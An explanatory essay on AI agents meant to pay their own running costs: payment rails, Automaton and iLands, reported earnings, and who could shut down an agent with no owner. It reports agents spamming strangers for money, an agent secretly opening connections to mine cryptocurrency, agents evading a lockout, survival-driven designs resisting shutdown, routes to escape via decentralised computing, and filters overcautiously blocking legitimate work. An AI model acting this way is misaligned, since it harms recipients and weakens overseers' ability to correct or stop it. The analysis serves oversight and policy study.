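Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, told investors in May 2026 that billions of agents would soon make transactions and that "they need rails that can keep up", PYMNTS reports. In November, OpenAI launched a wallet that uses ordinary cards. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, ChatGPT finds the goods. The customer reviews the items and total and approves the purchase with her face or fingerprint. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop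 sees the real one.

The customer keeps her card's usual protection in disputes, such as those over defective goods. This makes the card a better choice than USDC for someone who sends an agent to buy a bicycle. The wallet is still limited to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US, and some websites may block its purchases by accident. OpenAI expects that customers will later approve a category of purchases or a spending limit in advance, which would remove the interruption at every payment.

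Cards work less well for very small payments. A fixed processing fee of 30 cents per payment, for example, would be 60 times the price of one CoinGecko request. Even Visa accepts that traditional payments start to become uneconomical at this size. The law firm Fenwick adds in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that cryptocurrency works at all hours and across borders, and that developers can build spending limits into the code.

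Companies solved the problem of small payments long ago with prepaid credit. A customer pays $20 by card, and the seller deducts half a cent for each of the next 4,000 requests. This is cheap and familiar, and it suits an agent that uses the same three suppliers every day. It works much less well for an agent that needs a hundred suppliers once each, because somebody would have to open a hundred accounts and leave unused credit in most of them. x402 has an advantage in that case. According to BTC-ECHO, Circle itself proposes a similar division, with cards for purchases that a consumer starts and stablecoins for payments between machines.

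For an agent with a named owner, the choice of payment method is mostly about cost and convenience. A service such as Rain's can use stablecoins while the shop sees a normal card payment. The claim that agents need cryptocurrency doesn't hold for these agents, which make up most of the market companies are trying to serve.

The difference matters much more for an agent whose operator wants to stay anonymous or has disappeared. ChatGPT Wallet needs the customer's face or fingerprint, and even a purchase approved in advance starts with a cardholder. When her card expires, the agent can't apply for a new one. An agent with a private key has no such deadline, and x402 sellers don't have to ask who holds the key. It could keep buying data, and perhaps computing, as long as it had USDC that Circle hadn't blocked and could find willing sellers. Its payments would look the same as those of an agent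 whose owner tops up the wallet every month, so nobody can tell from the counts whether such an agent is already among the buyers.

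## Agents told to earn their own running costs

In 2026, several developers built agents whose stated purpose was to pay for themselves. The best known is Automaton, which the Canadian engineer Sigil Wen released in February as the first AI that "earns its existence". Reports of thousands of automatons appeared within days, but nobody has published audited figures for their earnings. The few people who reported both costs and earnings for such agents mostly described heavy losses. The best-documented sales came after a philosopher's post about an agent looking for work went viral.

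### How an automaton works

An agent that looks for work on its own costs money even when it finds none. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* describes how OpenClaw, a popular agent framework, wakes an agent at set intervals to check for tasks. Every check requires a call to the model, which the owner pays for. Wen wanted the agent to pay instead. He combined existing parts, including a wallet, the regular wake-up and x402 payments, into a system in which an agent must stop if it doesn't earn enough to keep running.

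*Automaton*, Conway Research's code page for the project, describes how an agent starts. The program creates an Ethereum wallet and uses it to get an API key for Conway Cloud, a service that rents servers and access to language models. It then asks the user for a name, the creator's address and a "genesis prompt", which tells the agent what to do. The model then runs in the usual agent loop, with tools for running code, publishing websites, registering domain names and making payments. Any income goes into the agent's wallet.

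A separate routine monitors the balance. The agent uses the best models when it has plenty of credit. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks. At the critical level, it uses the model as little as possible while "seeking any path to revenue", and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

Every agent also receives a written constitution of three laws, in order of priority. The first forbids harm, theft and deception, and takes priority over the agent's own survival. The second requires the agent to live by honest work that others choose to pay for, and rules out spam and scams. The third forbids it to deny what it is, but does not require it to obey strangers. The creator ranks above strangers and may audit every change, but the laws override the purpose the creator wrote. Conway Research describes limits on how often an agent can rewrite its own code,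 but mentions no cap on payments. The only limits on spending it describes are cost-saving measures that begin when credit runs low.

The agent can't edit the constitution, but whether it obeys still depends on the model. Anyone launching a copy can delete the laws first, because the software's licence lets people change it freely. An agent that is nearly out of money has to look for any available income while using its cheapest model. In the prompt injection tests that Schneier quoted, OpenAI's cheaper models were easier to mislead than its best one. An automaton may therefore have its worst judgement when it has the most to gain from breaking the rules.

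A successful automaton is supposed to reproduce by renting another machine, putting money in a new wallet and writing the child's genesis prompt. In Spore.fun, a token's price triggered copying, whereas the automaton's model appears to make that decision itself.

### Who operates an agent with no operator

Conway Research advertises an agent with "No human operator required". This is true only in the sense that no person has to approve each step after setup. A person still has to download the program, write its purpose and start it. A new wallet is empty, so somebody has to supply the first money. Creators can add funds with a command in the software, and a child agent gets its first money from its parent.

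People also run the services that the agent buys. In a note on the code page, Wen wrote that he had bought more servers for Conway Cloud. *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, an anonymous OKX post, describes the agent as open-source but the cloud service as closed-source and commercial. According to the post, Conway's servers keep the accounts, check the payments and hold the keys to the model providers' services. The models that Conway Research lists include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. Conway has an account with each of these companies, so an automaton doesn't need its own.

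It is less clear how much of the bill Wen paid himself. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, reports that he loaded server credits $1,000 at a time and that the agents used them up within minutes. He also said he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. If the agents paid Conway the full price, Wen was only advancing the money until their payments arrived, but if they paid less, he was subsidising them. Either way, these supposedly independent agents depended for a while on his personal credit for their computing.

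### What the automatons earned

According to Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, the launch site announced that the first automaton was already alive and added, "It is running. It is earning." The quoted announcement gives no amount. In the interview, Wen was vague about which strategies made money. He said that agents with a profitable method, such as one for betting on Polymarket, would keep it to themselves, as human traders do. That is a good reason to keep methods secret, but Wen could still have published how many agents earned more than they spent.

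The number of agents is also uncertain. Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course*, reports that more than 18,000 had registered within days. Registration shows that a program once started, but not that it kept running or that a different person was behind each one. A single agent can create hundreds of others. *Surviving as an AI Agent* (Tiphis), an article published in the name of an agent called Fortune Cat, claims that the agent has 371 children. If children registered too, 49 agents with that many children each could account for all 18,000.

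Fortune Cat's child agents had all stopped by the time of the article. They were short-lived workers for particular tasks and weren't meant to continue its lineage. Fortune Cat itself had run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours and had about $7.61 in credit left. The article lists "Revenue Models That Actually Work", starting with technical articles that readers might tip, and ends by asking for tips, but it doesn't report any revenue.

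One user did report both income and spending. In *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, vmxd relays the result of a 14-day run in which an agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on model calls and earned nothing. vmxd doesn't name the software, but the sales pitch in the article closely matches Automaton's. The agent had no customers and spent the two weeks preparing to sell, with goals such as "Create live proposal batch #265" and "Draft outreach sequence".

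The model calls cost about 12 cents an hour, far below the dollar an hour used earlier as a very low estimate, although the user's own computer may have added to the cost. Cheap computing therefore didn't solve the problem. vmxd praised the engineering but argued that a wallet only lets an agent spend, while earning also requires customers, a reputation and a way to reach buyers. The agent counted a task as complete once it had written a proposal, even if nobody had read it.

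As with Truth Terminal, strangers soon launched a token, called CONWAY. According to Nancy, its market capitalisation briefly exceeded $11 million and then fell sharply. Its promoters claimed that part of the trading fees went to Wen. If so, memecoin traders may have helped pay for Conway's servers, but their money wouldn't count as the agents' earnings.

Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) asked whether any independent party had audited the wallets, permissions and copying. No audit is publicly known, nor is a reliable count of the automatons still running. A May 2026 copy of SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research* shows that the code was still public and had 4,524 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). That is a lot of interest for a three-month-old project, but people can bookmark code without running it.

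### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, responded to Wen's announcement on 19 February 2026 with "Bro, this is wrong." ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reproduces the start of his post, in which he objects to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs", meaning that people get less opportunity to notice and correct what an AI does. He argued that for now this produces "slop" that solves no useful problem and isn't even much fun, and that once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, it would maximise the risk of an irreversible bad outcome for humanity.

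CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* reports his other complaint, that Automaton wasn't really independent because it depended on OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought calling such an agent sovereign taught people to ignore their reliance on large companies, a habit that Ethereum's supporters were trying to break. He wrote that the task of this era was to choose AI's direction rather than to speed it up. A year earlier he had described the better direction as "mecha suits for the human mind", meaning AI that makes people more capable instead of acting without them.

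The 14-day run is a small example of what he meant by feedback distance. A person who checked the agent on the first evening would have seen that it was writing proposals for nobody and could have given it a different task. The rule about money didn't provide that correction. The agent could tell from its falling balance that it was failing, but not why, and it kept producing more of the same.

If OpenAI or Anthropic can cut off an agent's model, people still have a way to correct the agent, so the dependence Buterin criticised also limits the danger he feared. Wen could have answered the complaint about dependence by moving the agents to a freely downloadable model on computers that nobody could trace, but this would have made Buterin's complaint about danger much stronger. Buterin's position is consistent if he opposed both the agent and the misleading description of it, but the risk he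 described would come mainly from a future version with fewer dependencies.

Wen is not known to have replied to Buterin directly. The nearest thing to a reply is in the interview, which has the same date as Buterin's post and may have come before it. Wen said it was safer to build such agents in the open, where other people could watch them develop, than in private. Open code does let outsiders look for faults, but it also helps people who want to remove the constitution, and the records of what the agents bought and earned are partly on Conway's closed servers.

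Other people defended the experiment more than the claims made for it. Nader Dabit, formerly of the cryptocurrency company Eigen Labs, said the industry needed more experiments like this and that bad ideas could fail on their own. Wei Dai of the investment firm 1kx thought telling people what not to build was futile, and preferred to shape the platforms that such agents run on. Bankless wanted tests in controlled settings and shared Buterin's concern about agents without meaningful oversight. It also pointed out that Automaton makes survival the goal, when researchers already worry about models that try to avoid being switched off. In comments that Nancy quotes, Denis Romanovskiy of the software company Softswiss doubted that current agents could plan and remember well enough to work reliably without supervision.

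### Agents that email strangers for work

iLands, a platform that appeared in July 2026, gave agents a similar reason to earn. Users create agents with names and personalities, and each agent spends credits, called tokens, whenever it acts. An agent without tokens enters "Deep Rest" until somebody adds more. The tokens aren't cryptocurrency, so the agents don't necessarily have wallets.

In a statement that Smith (2026) posted on 10 September, the founder, Kaixin Tang, said that about 1,000 tokens represent a dollar of computing. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend an average of 230 a day, or 23 cents. Tang said that 173 of the more than 27,000 agents had run out of tokens. The rest were not necessarily supporting themselves, because many were new and the starting tokens alone last 13 to 43 days at the average rate. Tang also said the company was covering a lot of the cost.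 At 23 cents each, the 27,000 agents were using about $6,200 worth of computing a day.

In September, journalists and academics began to complain about emails from these agents. Ernie Smith, in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), describes receiving about half a dozen in two days from agents offering to do his research. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, received about 30 in a few days, according to menow.fr's *À court de tokens, des intelligences artificielles commencent à demander du travail*. An agent called Yun wrote that it had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20. Another used an AI-generated picture of a child. Koebler's *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026) describes the agents as doing useless tasks and then begging for money.

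Tang denied that the company had told the agents to send the emails. Even if that is true, an agent needs little independence to find this strategy. The platform gave the agents internet access, a shrinking balance and a reason to find customers, and email is one of the cheapest ways to reach strangers. Writing a message costs the agent a fraction of a cent, and the rule for its survival ignores the time recipients spend reading it. The rule therefore rewards spam if even a few people reply. iLands later added a way to unsubscribe.

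A few agents found buyers. On 9 September, an agent called Pip emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher who works on machine minds, to ask for small paid jobs. According to the platform's account, reported in newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*, Shevlin posted the email on X and one user then offered Pip a $20 job. A day later, another paid it $50 to describe what being an AI agent is like. Shevlin's post also led Bronsdon (2026) to commission some writing, as he explains in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*. The post had well over a million views by the time he wrote about it.

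If Pip received the whole $70 and spent the average 23 cents a day, the two payments would cover about ten months of its running costs. On these figures, Pip comes closer to covering its costs than any other agent here with reported numbers. But its customers came because of a viral post and were paying largely for the novelty of having an AI write about itself. Another agent sending the same email is unlikely to get a million views. The platform may also charge Pip less than its computing costs to provide.

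iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* counted 77,508 active agents on 23 October 2026. It features a singer that licensed two songs for $100 and a novelist that found its first paying reader. The company chose these examples, and it doesn't give the number of agents that have earned anything or covered their costs. Its count of active agents also leaves out those in Deep Rest, so it can't show how many have run out.

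### Sovra and other reports from builders

Sovra's builders make a stronger claim about their agent, which draws cartoons. In EigenCloud's *From wallet to company*, they write that it runs in a secure enclave, increases its own funds and reinvests its revenue without human intervention, and that it "sustains itself financially". They don't publish its revenue, its costs or the period the claim covers. They also don't identify the buyers, so it is unclear whether the money came from people who wanted cartoons.

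The enclave's attestation doesn't show who pays the bills, so it can't confirm that Sovra covers its own costs. EigenCloud also has an interest in the result, since the same post predicts that companies run by agents will become a trillion-dollar class of investment. Sovra might well cover its costs, because a program that draws a few cartoons a day could be very cheap to run. Its hosting bills and a list of payments for its cartoons would be enough to check.

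In the most useful report, Manifund's research funding application *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, a developer in Poland describes a failed attempt. In August 2026, the developer gave an agent a server and 21.5 USDC and told it to pay for itself. A month later the wallet contained 22.61 USDC, a gain of 5%, but the developer was paying about $10 a day for the server. The developer estimates that the agent's earnings were roughly 125 times too low, but a full month of server costs would be about $300, or 270 times the $1.11 that the agent earned.

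The agent's work seems to have been good. It made 50 submissions to bounties, which are tasks with a posted reward. Nobody rejected any of them, and two came first, one against 128 people. All its income came from bounties that people had posted, and it never sold a product. The developer then looked for buyers among the 15,155 services listed in the x402 registry and found about $32,000 of sales in 30 days. A single seller of gift cards made 68% of those sales. The others averaged about 68 cents each for the month, and the median was two cents. On another marketplace, OpenTask, 290 agents offered services and none had ever won a contract.

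The developer is asking for $8,000 to continue the project and so has a financial interest in the reported results, but anyone can check the wallet. The developer also acknowledges in the application that one agent run by one person can't show whether agents generally can cover their running costs. The application's registry figures are consistent with Hodge's low estimate of what agents spend through x402, although the two measure different things.

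*79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post written in the name of the agent samiopenlife, describes an even more expensive run. The agent had a budget of $30 a day and earned its only $50 in the second week, by building a bot for a client. *The Graveyard*, from another project called build or die, lists 66 agents that had stopped, most of them after their deposits ran out, though users shut down some earlier. The list covers only stopped agents, so it can't be used to work out what share of the project's agents failed. Some of those listed weren't attempts at a business, including one that only wrote the date to a file over and over.

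| Agent | Period | Reported costs | Reported earnings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent matching Automaton's description | 14 days | $39.26 for the model | $0 | A user's figures, from vmxd |
| Fortune Cat | More than 230 hours | Not given | Not given | The agent's own post, from Tiphis |
| Pip | A few days in September 2026 | $0.23 a day, if average | $70 in two payments | The platform's account, from newmoney |
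| Sovra | Not given | Not given | Not given | Its builders, from EigenCloud |
| Bounty agent in Poland | About a month | About $300 for the server | $1.11 | Its operator, from Manifund |
| samiopenlife | 79 days | About $2,370 | $50 | The agent's own post, from samiopenlife |

None of these figures comes from an audit, and the sample isn't random. People who lose money get a good story out of it, while those with a profitable agent may prefer to stay quiet, as Wen suggested. The table is therefore weak evidence about how often agents make a profit, but better evidence that cheap computing, a wallet and a strong instruction to earn aren't enough to make an agent profitable.

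### Why paid work is not yet profit

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects. Human reviewers judge whether a client would accept the result. The best agent at launch produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. That score probably understates what agents can do now, because models have improved a great deal since then. But even a much higher score wouldn't show that agents could support themselves, because the benchmark doesn't test whether they can find work.

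Suppose an agent attempts jobs that each pay $200 if the client accepts the work, and it spends $6 on each attempt. If clients accept 2.5% of its work, it earns an average of $5 per attempt and loses $1. If they accept 10%, it earns $20 and makes a $14 profit. But if it also has to send 300 messages, at 5 cents each, to get each job, that adds $15 per attempt, and it loses $1 even at the 10% acceptance rate. In practice, the agent would need a much higher acceptance rate than this calculation suggests, because clients would stop hiring an agent whose work they usually had to reject.

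Nobody rejected the work of the bounty agent in Poland, but it earned only about 2 cents per submission, while its server cost about $6. To break even, an agent has to do good work, but it also needs customers who can find it, prices above its costs and clients who pay before its money runs out.

Better models will help with some of this, since they could finish more jobs, waste less money on retries and recognise sooner that a plan isn't working. But if a new model makes a type of work profitable, anyone can use it for the same work, and competition would push the price of that work towards the cost of running the model. An agent would make a lasting profit only if it had something the others couldn't easily copy, such as a good reputation or regular customers. Pip's fame gave it a small advantage of this kind, while the agent that wrote 265 batches of proposals had none.

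## Who could stop an agent that has no owner

Suppose an agent did find regular customers for translating product manuals. It takes in about $900 a month and spends $700, paying its own bills from a wallet that holds $20,000 in ether and USDC. Then its operator disappears without leaving anyone her passwords. By the practical definition, the agent is now ownerless, since nobody controls it, pays for it or is responsible for it. But other people still own the computer it runs on, the model it uses and the website where it finds customers, and any of them can refuse to serve it.

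### What the agent still needs from others

The company that provides the model receives every request the agent makes and can refuse any of them. It might notice a problem through payment records, a failed identity check, or software that screens requests. *Personal digital sovereignty* (Rašić, 2026) gives an example of such screening. Since June 2026, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has switched from the model Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8 whenever an automated classifier flags a message as being about cybersecurity. But this filter is designed to detect dangerous requests, so it would not reveal that an agent has no owner if the agent only makes harmless ones, such as a request to translate a dishwasher manual.

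The hosting company can stop the program most directly, by deleting the server. It would probably notice an unpaid bill, strange traffic or a complaint from another company. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed how much it matters who controls the machines. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that Hugging Face locked OpenAI's agents out on 13 July, but they turned back to OpenAI's systems and continued until 19 July. OpenAI's monitoring then flagged the activity, and the company began shutting them down. Hugging Face had the strongest reason to stop the agents but could only keep them off its own machines. Marino and Juels mention another case, in which Alibaba researchers discovered that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

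The agent's website also needs a domain name, which a registrar rents out, usually a year at a time. The registrar and the organisation that runs the ending, such as .com, can both suspend the name. They mostly do so after a fraud complaint or a court order, or when the holder doesn't answer questions about the contact details. Losing the name wouldn't stop the program, but customers could no longer find it.

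Freelance marketplaces, email services and social networks can suspend the agent's accounts or ask for an identity document. They usually notice an agent because users complain, as recipients of the iLands emails did. Qu and colleagues write that many of the risks agents already face come from platforms suspending accounts, limiting automated requests and changing policies. Circle can freeze the agent's USDC, and an exchange can refuse to convert its ether.

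Nearly all of these parties respond to harm, complaints or missed payments, so an honest agent that pays on time gives them little reason to investigate. A routine requirement would be more likely to stop it, such as a marketplace asking every seller to renew an identity check. Hetzscholdt (2026) writes in *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032* that no leading model can yet complete every step of copying itself without help, and that identity checks are one of the main obstacles. This claim comes from a newsletter's summary, so it deserves less weight than a published test.

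### A company's model and an openly released one

If the model's provider closed the agent's account, the agent might switch to an openly released model. Anyone can download such a model, and its developer can't recall the copies. Somebody still has to run the model, and there are two ways to arrange this.

A hosting company can run an open model and charge for each request. Several companies may offer the same model, so an agent refused by one may be able to use another. But each company can screen requests and refuse customers, just as the developer of a closed model can.

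The agent could instead rent machines and run its own copy of the model. No model company would then see its requests, and only the owner of the machines could cut it off. But this would be expensive. Allen and colleagues report that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can run DeepSeek-R1, a large open model from early 2025 with 671 billion parameters. If each chip costs $4 an hour, the total is $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month. The translation agent takes in $900 a month, and at this rate its savings would last 13 days. A hosting company can offer the same model cheaply because it spreads the cost over many customers.

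A smaller model costs far less to run. Nous Research described a 40-billion-parameter model as compact enough to run on an Nvidia 3090, a graphics card made for home computers. The agent could probably afford to rent such a card, but smaller models usually make more mistakes, which are especially harmful to an agent with nobody to correct it. This trade-off should become less severe as developers fit more ability into small models.

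### Decentralised computing markets

An agent that runs its own copy doesn't have to rent from a large cloud company. Networks such as Akash, Theta and io.net let customers rent computers from many separate owners around the world. Allen and colleagues call these decentralised physical infrastructure networks. The owners earn cryptocurrency for supplying hardware, which can range from a rack in a data centre to a single consumer machine.

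Some networks set prices only by a machine's capacity, while Theta ties rewards to how quickly a machine finishes a task. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a more automated system in which owners would list their hardware, prices and performance on a blockchain, agents would bid from their own wallets, and a smart contract would assign the machines and pay for them. Xu presents this as a design for the future, so it isn't evidence that agents already buy computing this way.

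A customer has limited ways to check what they are getting. An owner might exaggerate a machine's speed or list one machine as several small ones. Allen and colleagues say the networks need ways to catch and penalise such owners, and should at least publish the speed of the connections between machines. The customer also trusts a stranger with the program. Unless the machine has a working secure enclave, its owner may be able to read everything on it, including the key to the agent's wallet.

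Checks on customers matter for stopping an agent. A market that rents out machines and requires only payment from a wallet has no record of who the operator is, so it has no way to tell that she has disappeared. The owner of each machine can still end the job by switching the machine off.

The networks compete mainly on price, but the available figures for savings come from their own advertising. In late 2025, Theta advertised savings of 50–70% on chips such as the H100, and Akash reported average savings of 70–85% compared with Amazon's cloud. Allen and colleagues still relied on these figures in the August 2026 edition of their survey. If the $4 price were Amazon's, Akash's discount would reduce the cost of the 16 chips to between $6,900 and $13,800 a month, still about 8 to 15 times the translation agent's income.

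The hourly price can also be misleading. Allen and colleagues recommend comparing how much text a customer gets per dollar. A machine that costs half as much per hour but works at a third of the speed costs 50% more for the same text.

A decentralised network's speed depends heavily on where its machines are. Fast cables connect the chips in an ordinary data centre, but machines in a decentralised network usually communicate over the public internet. In November 2025, the delay between Amazon's data centres on the east and west coasts of the US was about 73 milliseconds. A language model writes one word fragment at a time. If half the model ran on each coast and every fragment required one such delay, the delays would add about 73 seconds to an answer of 1,000 fragments. This is too slow for a conversation but may be acceptable for work such as document review, which Allen and colleagues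 consider a promising use of these networks.

A capable model can therefore run on chips rented in these markets, but no agent with published earnings could afford it. An agent that could afford the 16 chips would have good reason to rent them in one building, where a single owner could turn them all off.

### Three meanings of "cannot be stopped"

Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) covers a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, a Romanian article on the same report, the report's author, Ben Hayum, expects the greatest danger from agents that obtain computing power, copy themselves across networks and resist shutdown. He warns that no mechanism could stop them if they built resilient, decentralised and untraceable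 infrastructure. Whether he is right depends on what "stop" means and which part of the agent is to be stopped.

"Unstoppable" can mean that no single party has the power to stop something. Ether in a wallet and most smart contracts are unstoppable in this sense, because the ledger doesn't depend on any one computer.

People also call something unstoppable when stopping it would take coordination. Suppose the translation agent has copies with five hosting companies, and each company has a 90% chance of deleting its copy within a day of being asked. If the companies act independently, the chance that all five copies are gone by the next day is 59%. With twenty companies, it is 12%. A surviving copy with access to the wallet could then rent servers for new copies. But if all the copies call the same company's model, that company can disable them by closing their accounts, however many hosts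 there are.

An agent may also keep running because nobody has both the power and a reason to stop it. The translation agent's host earns money from it, the police have no crime to investigate, and the operator's family may not know it exists. Even when an agent does harm, its host may be in a country where the victim's courts have no authority.

Decentralised infrastructure affects these parts of an agent differently.

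| Part of the agent | Who can stop it alone | What several parties could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ether in the wallet | Nobody without the private key | Exchanges can refuse to convert it |
| USDC in the wallet | Circle | Exchanges can refuse it too |
| A smart contract the agent has deployed | Usually nobody | Wallet and website providers can warn users |
| One running copy | The owner of the machine | No coordination needed |
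| Copies on many machines | Nobody, unless the copies share a supplier | Hosts can delete copies faster than new ones appear |
| A company's model | The company | No coordination needed |
| The file of an open model | Nobody | Hosts can refuse to run it |

Blockchains hold some money that no single party can freeze and run some contracts that no single party can stop. Computing markets give an agent weaker protection. Stopping it takes coordination only if its copies run on computers with different owners and no shared supplier. Neither technology removes anyone's legal authority or motive to stop an agent, although payments without names can make it harder to work out whom to contact.

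### When deleting the agent isn't enough

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. It points out that the usual argument for an off switch assumes that people notice the danger in time, that they can reach the components responsible, and that switching them off doesn't create a greater hazard. The translation agent would probably meet all three conditions. Marino and Juels describe a hypothetical agent that wouldn't. When told to increase its holdings, it launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Deleting the agent doesn't remove the contract, which can go on attracting victims.

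The other difficult case is an agent that has spread to thousands of private computers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that AI is fairly straightforward to shut down while it remains in data centres, but that it is unclear whether anyone could shut it down once it has spread widely beyond them. Finding the hardware might be impossible. The paper suggests research into last resorts such as turning off parts of the electrical grid. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) discusses using other AI systems to hunt down a rogue agent or compete with it for computing power, but describes these ideas as hypothetical. Replacing the affected computers and networks would be much more reliable, though very expensive.

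Last resorts such as cutting the power to a city would make sense only against a catastrophic threat, because they would do far more harm than a small agent that translates manuals or even sends spam. That is a good reason to act while an agent still depends on a few companies that can refuse to serve it.

### Proposals for monitoring, limits and identification

Qu and colleagues recommend watching for unusual patterns of automated purchasing. A hosting company might look for an account that rents a server, installs a program and then uses that program to open more accounts. Qu and colleagues also suggest extra costs or delays for fully automated participants, and checks that distinguish people from software in sensitive settings. If an agent caused harm, the authorities could freeze or seize its USDC with Circle's help, but they would generally have to wait until its ether reached an exchange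 or a company that holds keys for its customers.

Marino and Juels propose safeguards at several stages. Developers would test agents before release for their ability to use cryptocurrency and their tendency to misuse it. Wallets would limit spending or require a second signature from a person, and smart contracts would include kill switches. Exchanges would adapt their fraud-detection systems to look for agents, and platforms could ask for evidence of human approval, such as a fingerprint, before an unusual transaction.

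If a wallet requires the operator's signature as well as the agent's, the agent can't spend its money after the operator disappears, and it stops once its prepaid services run out. This protects the public only if the operator chose such a wallet, and someone who wanted an unstoppable agent wouldn't. Requirements at exchanges and platforms apply whichever wallet the operator chose.

In the Hyperdimensional essay on the July incident, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, proposes giving AI agents identifiers. An agent acting for a person would have an identifier that led back to that person, so a shop or website could see who was responsible. An agent with no responsible person would have a different kind of identifier. It could continue to trade as long as it obeyed the law, but companies could refuse to deal with it and freeze its assets if it committed crimes. Ball would still restrict what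 it could do in the physical world, for example by preventing it from buying houses or operating bulldozers.

Ball opposes a complete ban because he thinks it would push agents that could have earned money honestly towards crime. He compares this to how the war on drugs worsened some harms of the drug trade. The argument depends on agents being able to cover their costs through honest work, but Ball himself expects competition between agents to push wages for ordinary online jobs down to subsistence level. Permission to trade doesn't help an agent that can't cover its costs legally. Registration might still help the authorities tell harmless agents from dangerous ones.

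If the identifier refers to one running copy of a model, a banned agent might return as a new copy with a clean record. Ball's other option is to tie the identifier to the model, so that enough crimes by its copies would exclude every ownerless agent that uses it. He expects AI agents to do most or all of the research at AI companies within a few years, and thinks this rule would give them a reason to make future versions of themselves behave well. But the rule would also punish agents that had done nothing wrong.

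Hayum's report makes eight recommendations. According to Novosti's Serbian article *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, they include tests for sovereign agents, new laws on identity checks and payments, and international limits on the release of open models. CNAS's *Featured Reports* mentions draft export controls from Beijing that may signal a move away from China's support for open models. Such limits could keep future models out of an ownerless agent's reach, but they can't remove the copies people already have. Ball suggests instead that people may need more open models to defend themselves.

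When an AI agent harms someone, courts currently hold its developer, deployer or operator responsible, not the software, according to Qu and colleagues. If nobody can find the operator, a victim could try to show that a developer or host was at fault, but a company that sold an ordinary service without knowing of the harm may not be liable. Qu and colleagues discuss giving ownerless agents a limited legal status, so that courts could fine them and require them to carry insurance or post a bond. They warn that people could use this status to avoid blame, so they would also hold liable anyone who materially helped the agent or profited from it. Insurance would have to be in place before the operator disappeared, because the agent's wallet may not hold enough to compensate a victim.

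### Privacy, evasion and lawful users

Identity checks could expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Ball wants to protect anonymous speech, and suggests a system could confirm that an account belongs to a person without revealing who. He would not allow anonymous access to large-scale computing. This compromise protects most people but would miss many small agents. The translation agent needs only a cheap server and a model hosted by another company, so the check would apply to that company. Extending the check to every cheap server would also affect journalists, activists and hobbyists.

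Governments have other reasons to want hosts to know their customers. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access by Chinese companies, according to CNAS (2026). A host can't apply a rule about nationality without finding out who its customers are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* would extend such checks to online financial services and freelance platforms, which an agent needs in order to earn money.

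Some hosts and exchanges will not cooperate, and Qu and colleagues argue that central control can make such agents rarer but can't rule them out. Making them rarer is still worthwhile. The market-summary agent described earlier pays $110 a week for its model and server and has $15 left over. If identity checks forced it to use suppliers that charged 15% more, it would lose money. But a highly profitable criminal agent could easily pay the difference, so the checks might remove the harmless agents first. Qu and colleagues also point out that a few agents could do great damage, as a few early computer viruses did.

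The greatest burden might fall on ordinary customers. Rašić gives several examples of AI companies' filters blocking legitimate work. The programmer Armin Ronacher asked his agent to download and compile the programming language PHP, and a filter blocked the request as harmful. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, complained of frequent security stops during work that had nothing to do with security.

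Monitoring for ownerless agents would probably produce even more false alarms because such agents are so rare. Suppose a hosting company has a million customers that buy servers automatically, and 100 of them are ownerless agents. A system that detects 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the other customers would flag 95 agents and about 10,000 legitimate customers. If the company deleted every flagged server, more than 99% of the deletions would be mistakes.

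A host could reduce the damage by giving flagged customers two weeks to confirm that a person is responsible for the account before it deletes anything. The check would have to be one that software can't easily complete alone. Most real customers could do this in a few minutes, though some who are ill or travelling would need more time. The translation agent has nobody who could reply, so its silence would be better evidence that it has no owner than its pattern of purchases.

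## Are these agents precursors of self-funding AI?

The agent that translates manuals is invented, and no real agent described so far has reached its position. Some researchers nonetheless see Truth Terminal, Spore.fun and similar projects as early steps towards AI that pays for itself and has no owner. The argument has five premises:

1. Software can hold money without anyone's permission.
2. Language models can attract or earn money.
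3. An agent can turn that money into computing without a human.
4. The agent can keep doing this as prices, customers and rules change.
5. Somebody will release such an agent, or one will set itself up.

A single agent has to meet all five conditions at once, which is much harder than finding one example of each. Truth Terminal attracted money but couldn't sign a payment, while the bounty agent in Poland had money to spend but earned almost nothing.

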